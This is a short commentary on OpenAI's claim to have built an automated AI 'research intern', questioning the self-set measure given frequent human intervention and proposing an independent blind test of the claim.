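In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days.

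OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the outcome and announced the result. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Whether the company met its goal depends on how much help "under human direction" allows. A human intern also needs a supervisor, but an intern who needed help with most tasks of that length would not normally get credit for finishing them alone.

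An outside group could test the claim by giving the system research tasks that OpenAI had not seen, setting in advance how much people may help it, and having researchers judge the results without knowing which came from the AI. OpenAI's March 2028 target, an automated researcher, will need a similar test.
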